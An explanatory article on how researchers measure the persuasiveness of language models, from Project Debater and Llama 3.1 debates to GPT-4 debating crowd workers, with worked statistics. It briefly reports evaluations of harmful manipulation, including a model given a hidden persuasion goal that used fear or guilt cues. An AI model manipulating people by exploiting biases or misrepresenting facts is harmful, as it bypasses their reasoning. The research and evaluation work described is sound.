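# Measuring how persuasive large language models are in debate and argument

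## How persuasion by a language model is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large amounts of text. They can argue for a position, answer objections and keep a conversation going for as long as the other side wants. Since 2019 researchers have had debating programs, and later language models, argue with members of the public, debate practised speakers in front of an audience, or try to persuade another model. A persuasive chatbot could help someone quit smoking or drop a conspiracy belief, but it could also be used for fraud or propaganda. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assess, and some developers now test for it before release (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is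 in the Eye of the Evaluation*).

Persuasion here means a deliberate attempt to change what a person thinks, believes or does in a direction chosen beforehand, the definition used in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The definition doesn't specify how to tell whether an attempt worked, and studies measure this in quite different ways.

### The parts of a test

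In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people on a paid survey site to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. A web application then randomly connected each participant with a human or a language model, without revealing which, and the two exchanged typed messages for two to ten turns. Afterwards, the participant rated the same statement again.

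The participant is the persuadee, and whoever writes to her is the persuader. The policy statement is the topic. She is also the judge, because her second rating determines how well the persuader did. In other designs, the judge is an audience, a panel of outside raters, a formal rule or another model. The outcome is whatever the researchers record at the end. Here it is an attitude, but it can also be an act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) counts petition signatures as well as changes of opinion. Researchers use two other groups to interpret the outcome. The human comparator is a group of people who attempt the same task as the model, and the control group is made up of persuadees whom nobody tries to persuade.

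Whether a model seems as persuasive as a human depends on which humans it is compared with. Crowd workers paid by the hour are easier to match than champion debaters competing for a cash prize, and a headline about "human-level" persuasion may refer to either. The result also depends on the format. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model moved opinion on immigration further than the human advocate did, but the human advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the models held an interactive conversation. The conditions therefore differed both in who was arguing and in whether the persuadee could argue back, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two effects.

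### Three results that share one name

Researchers use the word "persuasiveness" for at least three kinds of result.

The most direct way to measure persuasion is to check whether the exchange changed a person's opinion or led her to do something she would not otherwise have done.

A cheaper method is to ask people how convincing a text seems, or which of two texts is more convincing. Noels and colleagues class such ratings as proxies, because a reader can find a message well argued without changing her opinion. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of .41 between a message's rated effectiveness and attitude, after correction for measurement error. This moderate correlation may overstate how well ratings predict persuasion, since people who already favor a position tend to think well of arguments for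 it. The message with the higher average rating therefore won't necessarily persuade more people.

Another measure is whether the persuader wins under a set rule. In a debate, votes decide the winner. In one automated game, the persuader has to get another model to say a secret codeword without noticing. In another, it plays a con artist, and its score is the number of dollars the other model hands over. Results are usually reported as a win rate, the share of contests one side wins, or as Bradley–Terry scores, which estimate each contestant's strength from many paired wins and losses. A win can coincide with a change of mind, as when an audience votes before and after a debate, but the rule need not require one.

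### From two ratings to an effect

Attitude change is the persuadee's rating after the exchange minus her rating before it. Alone, it is weak evidence of the persuader's effect, because ratings also change when people reconsider a question on seeing it a second time or mark the scale carelessly. Researchers therefore want the treatment effect, which is the average final rating in the group that met the persuader minus the average final rating in the control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) defines its persuasive effect this way. The usual unit is the percentage point (pp), one unit on a scale from 0 to 100.

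Subtracting one group's result from the other's is fair only if the groups were alike to begin with, so researchers assign persuadees at random. If persuadees could choose their partner, curious and undecided people might choose the chatbot more often, which would make it look more persuasive than it is. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that with random assignment, differences between the groups reflect the treatment plus some random noise.

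Part of that noise is easy to remove. By luck of the draw one group may start out slightly more favorable than another, so most analyses adjust for starting ratings. In its simplest form the adjusted effect is:

*(treated group after − control group after) − b × (treated group before − control group before)*

Here *b* measures how strongly a person's first rating predicts their last. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, *b* was 1.02. Ratings before and after correlated at .94 in the control group, so the first rating accounted for about 88% of the variation in the last (.94² ≈ .88). Adjusting for the first rating lets a study detect effects that ordinary differences between people would otherwise hide.

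Asking people for their opinion beforehand could affect the result, for instance if they stick to the answer they just gave. An influential set of experiments found little sign of this, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the finding rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers. Many chatbot studies recruit from similar pools, so the finding may apply better to those studies than to the general public.

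If the control group does nothing, the treated group differs from it both in having heard arguments and in having spent about ten minutes talking to a chatbot. An active control removes the second difference by giving the control group a similar conversation on an unrelated topic. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group talked with the model about travel. Half of the topics in that study concerned people's dealings with chatbots, so merely using one could plausibly have changed someone's answer.

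Some control groups also receive persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the control group information cards slanted toward the side the model argued for. Their results therefore show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. In the health part of the study, people who talked to one version of the model were less likely to become firmer in their view than people given the cards. Compared with an active control, the same model might well have shown a positive effect.

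### An invented example

In a made-up example, 300 people all rate their agreement with a statement at 40, which makes them mild opponents. One hundred then chat about travel as a control, 100 talk to a human persuader, and 100 talk to a model. Afterwards, average agreement is 41 in the control group, 48 in the human persuader's group, and 54 in the model's group.

The human's effect is 48 − 41 = 7 pp, the model's is 54 − 41 = 13 pp, and the model's advantage over the human is 6 pp. These effects need no adjustment because everyone started at 40. If the model's group had started at 42, with *b* equal to 1, the model's effect would fall to 11 pp.

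Suppose these averages arose as follows. In the control group, 20 people rose to 45 and the rest did not change. In the human's group, 40 rose to 45 and 30 rose to 60. In the model's group, 20 rose to 45 and 65 rose to 60.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Effect | Moved toward the statement | Went from opposition to support (above 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 41 | – | 20% | 0% |
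| Human persuader | 40 | 48 | 7 pp | 70% | 30% |
| Model | 40 | 54 | 13 pp | 85% | 65% |

Three press releases could accurately report results from the same 300 people in different ways. A cautious one could report that the model outperformed the human by six points on a 100-point scale. Another could report that the model moved 85% of people and the human moved 70%, which makes the two sound close. A third could report that the model converted more than twice as many opponents as the human did.

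The share of converts is especially sensitive to where people stand relative to the midpoint. If everyone in the human's group had ended at exactly 48 and everyone in the model's group at exactly 54, the averages would be the same as before, but the human would have converted nobody and the model everybody. Akbulut and colleagues count a "flip" when a persuadee crosses 50 in the direction the persuader wanted, so a move from 49 to 51 qualifies but a move from 10 to 45 does not. They compare groups by odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another.

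The same study can produce very different figures depending on the measure. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive than the various human groups by roughly 4 to 8 percentage points on the attitude scale. Among persuadees who had started out opposed, 48% supported the statement after talking to a model, against 24 to 34% after talking to a human. Both kinds of figure can be given in percentage points, but an effect of 13 points on the attitude scale does not mean that 13% of people changed their minds. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

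### Demand effects

Participants may also change their ratings without changing their views. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* describes this problem as participants distorting their behavior in a misguided attempt to please the experimenter. It is more likely in a persuasion test than in most experiments. Someone who gives her opinion of a tax, spends ten minutes with a partner who argues for it, and is then asked the same question again can guess which answer would count as a success.

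An active control does not solve this, because persuadees cannot tell from a chat about travel which answer the researchers hope for. The comparison between model and human is less vulnerable. If politeness added 3 pp to both effects in the invented example, the true effects would be 4 and 10 pp, and the model's advantage would still be 6 pp. The comparison would be biased only if persuadees were more eager to please one kind of partner than the other. Concealing whether the partner is a model or a human reduces that risk, as long as persuadees do not guess.

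The distortion may be small in practice. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five political-science designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling people the hypothesis did not alter the effects. But their work predates the chatbots in question, and a question on a form exerts less social pressure than a long conversation. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose a more cautious approach, in which researchers deliberately create the pressure, measure how far it shifts the answers, and treat that shift as a limit on the effect of unintended pressure.

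Other researchers ask participants what they thought the study was about. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), where a writing assistant slipped opinions into its suggestions, most people believed the study concerned their views on social media or their use of writing assistants. This check works less well when the persuader argues openly, because participants can then easily guess the purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues instead surveyed participants again five to ten months later and still detected some of the models' effect, which is hard to explain as politeness during the original session. Most of the effect had disappeared by then, however, and it is unclear from the follow-up how much of the lost effect was real opinion change that faded.

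### Manipulation and propensity

An effect of 13 percentage points does not show whether the persuader gave sound reasons or invented them. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that people can examine and reject, and manipulation as getting around their ability to reason by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar line and acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence. Philosophers have not settled the distinction either. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. In practice, researchers look for manipulation in the transcript, for example by counting appeals to fear or guilt, and measure the change of view separately.

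A model's capability to persuade is what it can do when asked, and its propensity is what it tends to do or agrees to do. Most studies instruct the model to persuade, and *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) objects that this overlooks everyday conversations, where nobody gives that instruction. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and found manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when they told it to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they did not. More frequent cues were not reliably associated with greater success.

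A persuasive model can also score low because it is unwilling to argue for a claim. Dementaviciute and colleagues asked models to persuade another model of false claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of defending it, which lowered its score. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

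## Debates judged by an audience: Project Debater and Llama 3.1

In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a motion, and the audience votes on it before and after the speeches. The side that gains more votes wins, so the result depends on how many opinions changed rather than on what the audience already believed. A speaker who raises support for an unpopular view from 10% to 25% beats an opponent whose support falls from 90% to 75%, even though most of the audience still agrees with the opponent.

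The listeners are both the people being persuaded and the judges, although neither speaker talks with any of them individually. These debates normally have no control group, so the swing in votes also includes people who would have changed their vote anyway.

### Project Debater against Harish Natarajan

IBM used this rule in the public debut of Project Debater, a debating system it had been developing since 2012. On 11 February 2019, at an IBM conference in San Francisco, the system faced Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships and European champion in 2012. Project Debater argued for the motion "We should subsidize preschool", and Natarajan argued against it. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two four-minute speeches and a two-minute summary. Natarajan spoke second in every round. The live audience had about 800 people, according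 to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*.

| Position | Before | After | Change | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 | 21 |
| Against subsidies (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 | 87 |
| Neither | 8% | 8% | 0 | – |

*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), IBM's own account of the project, gives the starting votes. The technology news site Synced (2019) reported the rise from 13% to 30%. The last row is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

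Natarajan won, but journalists disagreed about how to interpret the numbers. Project Debater's side lost 17 points, and Natarajan's gained the same 17. VentureBeat (2019) counted this shift twice, as 17% changing on each side, and concluded that the two had apparently tied at changing minds.

A more serious difficulty, which Slonim and colleagues acknowledge, is the lopsided starting vote. Project Debater could have gained at most 21 points, and only by persuading everyone in the hall who did not already agree with it, whereas Natarajan could have gained as many by persuading about a quarter of the people who did not yet agree with him.

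Two equally persuasive debaters could have produced the recorded vote. Suppose each won over the same share *p* of the people who began on the other side, and the 8% in neither camp stayed there. Natarajan would gain 79*p* points from the machine's supporters and lose 13*p* of his own, a net gain of 66*p*. This equals the observed 17 points when *p* is about 26%.

Very different debates could also have produced this result. If the machine persuaded nobody, Natarajan must have persuaded 22% of the people who started against him. If the machine persuaded all of its opponents, who made up 13% of the audience, he must have persuaded 38%. On these assumptions, Natarajan's success rate was between 22% and 38%, while the machine's could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%. The totals can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would need to match each person's first and second votes and count the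 moves in both directions.

Another remedy is to hold every debate twice and swap the sides, so that each contestant gets the popular position once. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) uses this method to compare TreeDebater, a debate system built on a language model, with an earlier system. Human listeners voted before and after each debate, and each system's score was the share of votes that shifted toward its side. TreeDebater's share was 3.5 times the other system's when both ran on Google's Gemini and 1.3 times when both ran on a DeepSeek model. Neither contestant was human, however. IBM's debate with Natarajan took place only once, without a swap of sides, so all 800 votes are reactions to a single event.

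The audience also knew which speaker was the machine. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who know or suspect that an AI is involved become more critical of the arguments, so this may have lost Project Debater votes. But Business Standard reported that the hall held hundreds of journalists, software engineers and technology industry insiders, some of whom may have been well disposed toward an IBM machine. The choice of motion probably helped the system too. IBM had kept the motion out of the system's training data, but IBM (2019) acknowledges in its slides that it picked this one from its test set because it thought the motion had a good chance of producing a meaningful debate.

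### The more informative speaker lost

The audience also judged which side had better enriched their knowledge, and 58% chose the machine while 20% chose its opponent. A majority of the audience had also found Project Debater more informative in June 2018, when it argued for subsidizing space exploration against Noa Ovadia, the 2016 Israeli champion, according to IBM's *AI learns the art of debate*.

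iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* reported that Natarajan was struck by how much information the system could put into context and form into an argument, and that he thought a person could use the same skills more subtly. The two results are less at odds than they look, and they do not establish that the machine supplied facts and the human supplied persuasion. Since 79% of the audience already favored subsidies, many of those who learned something from the machine probably agreed with it from the start, so their votes could not move further toward it, however good its speech was.

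Accounts of Project Debater's record conflict. Scientific American counts one win and one near-tie from 2018, while a Nature Asia press summary says the system had yet to win a debate. Slonim and colleagues mention two debates in June 2018, before a smaller audience than the one at the Natarajan debate. With so few debates, one win more or fewer would reveal little about the system's ability.

### Seventy-eight motions and no live audience

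Live debates before a large, impartial audience are hard to organize, and nobody could hold enough of them to measure a system across many topics. Slonim and colleagues therefore replaced the audience in their main evaluation with crowd workers who read and rated speeches.

Project Debater assembled its speeches using several components, unlike today's chatbots, which generate their text with a single model. One component searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made a claim about the motion or gave evidence for one, then ranked these sentences and sorted them by side. Another stored arguments that people had written or edited in advance and that fit many debates, such as the point that banning a product can create a black market. To prepare its rebuttals, the system listed claims the opponent might make, transcribed the opponent's speech, checked which of those claims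 had come up, and looked for a matching reply. A final component removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme, and fitted them into a template.

For the first test, the researchers collected up to nine opening speeches on each of 78 motions. These included one by Project Debater, one by a version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 that they had trained further for the task, and two by expert human debaters. Some of the others combined arguments that people had written or selected. Fifteen crowd workers read each speech without knowing its origin, imagined themselves in a debate audience, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic". Project Debater scored significantly lower than the experts and significantly higher than every other alternative. The researchers describe its gap with the experts as fairly small.

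A fuller debate was harder to test because no other automatic system could take part in one. The researchers gave 20 crowd workers three speeches for each motion: an opening by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert, and a second speech by Project Debater meant to answer the expert. The workers rated whether the first speaker had given a "decent performance". The average rating was above the neutral score of 3 for 75 of the 78 motions and at least 4 for 50 of them (64%).

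This second result is weaker than it may sound, partly because "decent" is a low bar. The human expert's speech was also recorded as a reply to another human's opening, not the machine's. The comparison groups were easy to beat. In one, the machine's second speech came from a debate on a different motion, which mainly checks that the crowd workers were paying attention. Slonim and colleagues concede that they did not compare the system with an experienced human in a full debate, and that using readers instead of a live audience was a compromise. Neither test recorded whether the readers' own opinions had changed, so the scores are only ratings of quality.

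On a further 36 motions, the researchers also found failures that one carefully chosen motion would not reveal. Project Debater put some arguments on the wrong side and others where they made no sense. Asked to support more use of artificial insemination, it brought up livestock. On whether to stop subsidizing athletes, it focused on their injuries and health problems and only partly addressed the subsidies. Its best-rated debates averaged 1,496 words over the three speeches and its worst-rated 793. The worst were shorter largely because the system discarded all low-confidence sentences, which sometimes left it with little to say.

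Slonim and colleagues concluded that debate lay outside the "comfort zone" of AI and that humans still prevailed at it. Programs had beaten people at chess and Go, where the rules define the winner and a program can learn from enormous numbers of games. A debate often has no clear winner, and researchers had no comparably large collection of structured debates to train on. A chess program can also win with moves that no human understands, whereas a debater has to make arguments that the audience can follow and accept. Slonim and colleagues presumed that a single system trained end to end would not easily master a task made up of so many skills. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, since GPT-2 had done worse than Project Debater on the opening speech alone.

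### Llama 3.1 against experienced debaters

Five years later, *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a single general-purpose language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B. The model faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five independent raters judged each debate with the speakers' identities removed. Each rater named a winner and scored the performances from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

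The debates followed the Oxford style, but the main result comes from the raters' verdicts on who won, not from changes in their votes. A rater can therefore name a side the winner even if she disagrees with it and has not moved toward it. This avoids the ceiling that limited Project Debater in 2019, because a side can win every verdict however popular its position was at the start. The raters did not know which speaker was the model, so they could not mark it down for being a machine unless they guessed from its style.

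Llama won 51.2% of the time. A percentage of 100 debates would be a whole number, so this figure presumably counts the 500 individual verdicts, of which 256 would have gone to the model. The verdicts are not independent, because five people judged each debate and each human debater appeared several times. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way if they were independent, and about 10 points if all five raters of a debate always agreed, since the study would then effectively contain 100 verdicts. The result is good evidence that the model was roughly level with these debaters, but it does not show that the model was better.

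The model ranked 6th of the 21 debaters on average performance score, although it won only half its debates. Its scores on individual qualities may explain the difference. Llama generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most qualities of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. If the performance score averages all of these, a debater who presents well can rank well above the middle without winning many more debates. If presentation had decided the verdicts, Llama should have won clearly more than half its debates.

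The averages in the ranking are also not equally reliable. Llama took part in all 100 debates, while each human debater took part in about five. A few unusually easy or tough opposing speeches, motions or raters could move a person several places up or down but would hardly change Llama's average. Luck may explain the places of some of the five people above Llama and some of the fifteen below it.

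Even with these cautions, the contrast with 2021 is large. Project Debater needed years of specialized engineering and still scored below human experts on an opening speech. A general-purpose model was competitive with experienced debaters over six turns, including in its use of evidence. The two studies used different humans, raters and questions, so the improvement cannot be quantified.

The result also does not cover current systems. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and much stronger models were available by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested newer models against champion debaters.

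### Why raters moved toward the side they named

Belluzzo and colleagues also recorded raters' stances on the motion before and after each debate. Raters tended to shift toward the side they had named as the winner, whether Llama or a human had argued it.

The arguments may have persuaded people, who then gave the win to the side that had shifted their views. In that case, win rates would be a rough measure of persuasion.

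A rater's verdict could also influence the stance she reports. Having just named a winner, she may find it awkward to say that she moved toward the loser, or did not move at all, and may adjust her answer to match. If she reports her final stance before naming a winner, her stated verdict cannot affect it, although a verdict she reached privately while reading still could.

Prior beliefs could produce the same pattern without either of these effects, because people judge arguments partly by what they already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) criticizes earlier research on debate for overlooking this influence on human judges. Suppose a rater's settled opinion of a motion is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, but she answers carelessly before the debate and marks 52. Afterward she marks 60. As a mild supporter, she is also somewhat more likely to think that the supporting side argued better.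 If she does, the data will show a shift of 8 points toward her chosen winner, although her opinion never changed.

All of these processes could operate whether the winner was a person or a model, so finding the pattern for both does not distinguish among the processes. It does make it less likely that raters rewarded Llama for sounding good without being moved by its arguments.

The pattern can also be strong when a debate barely changes opinion overall. Suppose three of the five raters name the supporting side as winner and move 6 points toward it, while the other two name the opposing side and move 6 points toward that. Average support for the motion rises by only 1.2 points, because most of the movement cancels out. Any estimate of how much the debate itself persuaded people would have to start from this average change, whatever the raters' verdicts.

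An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by asking all raters for their stance but only half of them to name a winner. If opinions changed equally in both halves, naming a winner did not cause the change. Comparing the five raters of the same debate would also help. Most of them should agree on the winner and move in the same direction if strong arguments are responsible, but they should split over the winner and move apart if prior leanings matter more.

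Most plausibly, the audience's verdict and its shift in opinion influence each other, and prior opinion affects both. The reported pattern is a correlation, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

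## Debates judged by the opponent: GPT-4 against crowd workers

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured persuasion by asking the debaters for their own opinions, whereas the raters who judged Llama 3.1 read debates they had taken no part in. Each participant debated online against either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave their opinion of the topic before and after the debate.

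The 900 participants were American adults on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They earned about $3 for a session of roughly 16 minutes and could take part only once. Each first filled in a survey on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Every five minutes, a program randomly assigned everyone who had finished the survey to debate a human or GPT-4. In half of the debates, one side received the other's survey answers, and GPT-4 had instructions to use them to make its arguments more convincing. This produced four types of debate, with 150 of each.

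The program also drew one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and assigned each debater a side. Before learning her side, the participant had one minute to rate her agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. She then had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterward she rated it again and guessed whether her opponent was a human or an AI.

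Salvi and colleagues rescored all ratings so that a higher number meant more agreement with the opponent. If a participant argued for uniforms and her support for them fell from 4 to 3, her agreement with the opponent rose from 2 to 3. Sides were assigned at random, so a participant who already disliked uniforms might have to defend them, and she would count as persuaded even if her opponent only strengthened her original view.

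### What the odds ratio means

The main analysis compares people who started from the same rating and estimates their odds of ending at a higher one. Debates between two humans without personal information are the baseline.

| Opponent | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
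| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. The other two intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with either no difference from the baseline or a sizable one. For example, GPT-4 without personal information could have been slightly worse than the humans or a good deal better.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A chance of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. An 81.2% increase in the odds is an odds ratio of 1.812.

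Suppose that 40% of people who debate a human finish on the opponent's side of the scale, which is odds of 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 1.812 gives 1.21, or a chance of about 55%, so the share would be 15 percentage points higher among people who debate GPT-4. If only 10% finished there after debating a human, the same odds ratio would raise the share to 17%. The odds ratio therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 was "81% more persuasive" or that it persuaded 81% of its opponents.

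The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), has nearly the same results. It covers 820 participants, because 40 of the debates between humans with personal information had not yet taken place. The odds were 81.7% higher for GPT-4 with personal information and 21.3% higher without it, though the second increase was again not significant.

The preprint also gives the average changes in raw points. People who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent, while people who debated GPT-4 with personal information moved 0.14 points toward it. On a scale from 0 to 100, these changes are −5.5 and +3.5 points. More than half of the 9-point gap therefore comes from people moving away from human opponents, and GPT-4's own gain is small.

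Salvi and colleagues suspect that people partly talked themselves into their assigned side, since they wrote their own case before seeing the opposing one. If so, GPT-4's arguments had to overcome that effect and were more persuasive than the 0.14 points suggest. A control group that wrote a case but faced no opponent would have shown how large the effect was. The experiment had none, so it can compare GPT-4 with human opponents but can't measure the effect of either alone.

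### "64% of the time"

Scimex reported in *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* that models such as GPT-4 were more persuasive than humans 64% of the time when the models had personal information about their opponents. Nobody named a winner in these debates, and no participant faced both a human and GPT-4, so the 64% is not a count of debates won.

The 64.4% figure is the odds ratio converted to a probability. An odds ratio *r* corresponds to a probability of *r*/(1 + *r*), and 1.812/2.812 is 0.644. Salvi and colleagues write that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time "given that they were not equally persuasive", a condition missing from the press summary.

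The invented case above shows how much the condition matters. After debating a human, 40% of people finish on the opponent's side, and after debating GPT-4 about 55% do. Now pick one person at random from each group:

- In 33% of such pairs, only the person who debated GPT-4 has finished on the opponent's side.
- In 18%, only the person who debated a human has.
- In the remaining 49%, the two have finished on the same side, so neither persuader did better.

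Leaving out the ties, GPT-4 comes out ahead in 64% of the pairs. Counting them, it comes out ahead in a third.

The conversion is exact for a yes-or-no outcome like this one but only approximate for a five-point scale. If ratings after human debates were spread evenly over the five points, an odds ratio of 1.812 would put GPT-4 ahead in 49% of pairs, level in 20% and behind in 31%. GPT-4 would then be ahead in 62% of the unequal pairs. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a range from 56% to 72%.

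### Crowd workers on assigned sides

The humans in this experiment were ordinary survey takers working under a time limit. Those with personal information about their opponent had no extra time to read it or work out how to use it. GPT-4 did not need the time, but its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. The humans wrote more, so GPT-4's advantage did not come from the length of its text. GPT-4's writing was more analytical and harder to read, while the humans told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent.

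Some participants may also have used a language model. Salvi and colleagues discarded and replaced 20 debates in which a human showed clear signs of doing so, and another 13 with unusable or incomplete answers. Any model use they missed would have made the human side more like GPT-4 and probably narrowed the measured gap in persuasiveness.

People assigned to defend a view they do not hold may argue badly, which would make GPT-4 look more persuasive than it is. Salvi and colleagues found that opponents' prior agreement with their assigned side made no significant difference to the result. Among opponents who argued for what they already believed, the odds were 122.8% higher for GPT-4 with personal information. This is evidence against the objection, but the interval runs from 6% to 367%, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

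GPT-4 with personal information had a clear effect on topics where people tend to hold weak or moderate opinions, such as whether to keep the penny. On the ten topics with the strongest opinions, which included race in college admissions, the odds were still 64.2% higher, but the interval ran from −14.7% to +216.1%. That estimate is not much lower than the overall one and rests on a third of the debates, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 fails on divisive topics. In Salvi and colleagues' preregistered analysis, which left out the humans with personal information, the effect was significant for all three groups of topics.

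The preprint also reports that the grouping, which came from a separate survey of 60 people, correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters felt about their topic. A better test would group debaters by their own first rating.

Salvi and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and leave open how persuasive models would be in ordinary online discussions, which have no assigned sides or timed stages. They also suggest comparing models with experts in debating or campaigning, which Hackenburg and colleagues later did.

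### What people believe about their opponent

Participants who had debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI about 75% of the time, while those who had debated a human guessed correctly only 52% of the time, which is about chance. The experiment therefore did not hide the model's identity well, and part of GPT-4's advantage could come from how people treat an opponent they believe is an AI.

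People who thought they had faced an AI had 37.4% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent. Salvi and colleagues note that people may find it easier to concede to a machine, or may have decided that an opponent with such good arguments must be an AI. When the researchers adjusted for people's guesses about their opponent, GPT-4 with personal information still had an advantage of 70.2%. The adjustment is imperfect because people guessed after the debate, which may have shaped their guesses.

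A cleaner method keeps the persuader the same and changes only what people are told about it. Tomaino (2026) describes such experiments in *From People to Prompts*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial opinion.

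People who believed they were talking to an AI disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing seems pointless to people who think they can't persuade the other side. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. People who don't argue also don't come up with new reasons for their own view, which leaves them more open to the opposing one.

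The AI's advantage shrank when participants were told that the AI could be persuaded or were given the goal of persuading their partner. Tomaino found that the AI lost its advantage when the message was one-way.

The second of these conditions matters for GPT-4's debates because Salvi and colleagues told participants to be as persuasive as possible and had everyone write a rebuttal. Tomaino's evidence suggests that believing the opponent was an AI helped GPT-4 less there than it would have in a casual conversation, and this belief probably does not explain most of the result. An openly labeled chatbot may benefit more in everyday use, when the user isn't trying to win an argument.

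Other experiments on labels do not all agree. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to messages against their own position when told that an AI had written them. People saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This explanation differs from Tomaino's and could apply to messages that readers cannot reply to, where Tomaino found no advantage. The two findings may be compatible, since people can be willing to hear an argument without changing their minds.

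Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a less favorable result for AI. Researchers at the University of Michigan asked 482 American adults to decide what to do in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. A chatbot then supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made people more confident in their choice, but a challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence, and it made the chatbot seem more machine-like. The study did not test whether a human adviser would have done better. It also concerned intimate decisions, on which people may give a machine's opinion little weight.

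*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* reports that people become more critical of arguments when they suspect an AI. An AI label therefore doesn't always have the same effect. It seems to help persuasion when people would otherwise have argued back, but may hurt it when they doubt that a machine understands the subject.

### Whether personal information helps

GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans only when it had personal information about its opponents. This does not show that the information made the difference, although the published paper originally concluded that it did. A significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other, so testing the effect of the information requires directly comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

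Salvi and colleagues originally reported this comparison as significant, with a *P* value of 0.04. (A *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.) In September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* after rerunning the analysis with the right reference group, which gave a *P* value of 0.07. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal information, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The corrected article states that this comparison alone cannot establish a benefit from personalization.

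The new *P* value is close to the old one, and the best estimate still favors personalization. The correction mainly removes a claim of certainty. That claim was important because warnings about tailored propaganda had cited this study for it. Anyone who cites the 2024 preprint or an early copy of the article will repeat the old figure.

Salvi and colleagues say that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. GPT-4 with the survey answers did better than humans with the same answers, but it may simply have been the better debater. To support the claim, the information would have to improve GPT-4's results more than it improved the humans' results, and neither change was significant by itself.

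It is also unclear how personalization would have worked. GPT-4's style hardly changed when it had the survey answers. Salvi and colleagues think it may have raised different issues, which their measures of style would not detect. For example, GPT-4 could argue for school uniforms by stressing cost to one person and discipline to another, in much the same tone.

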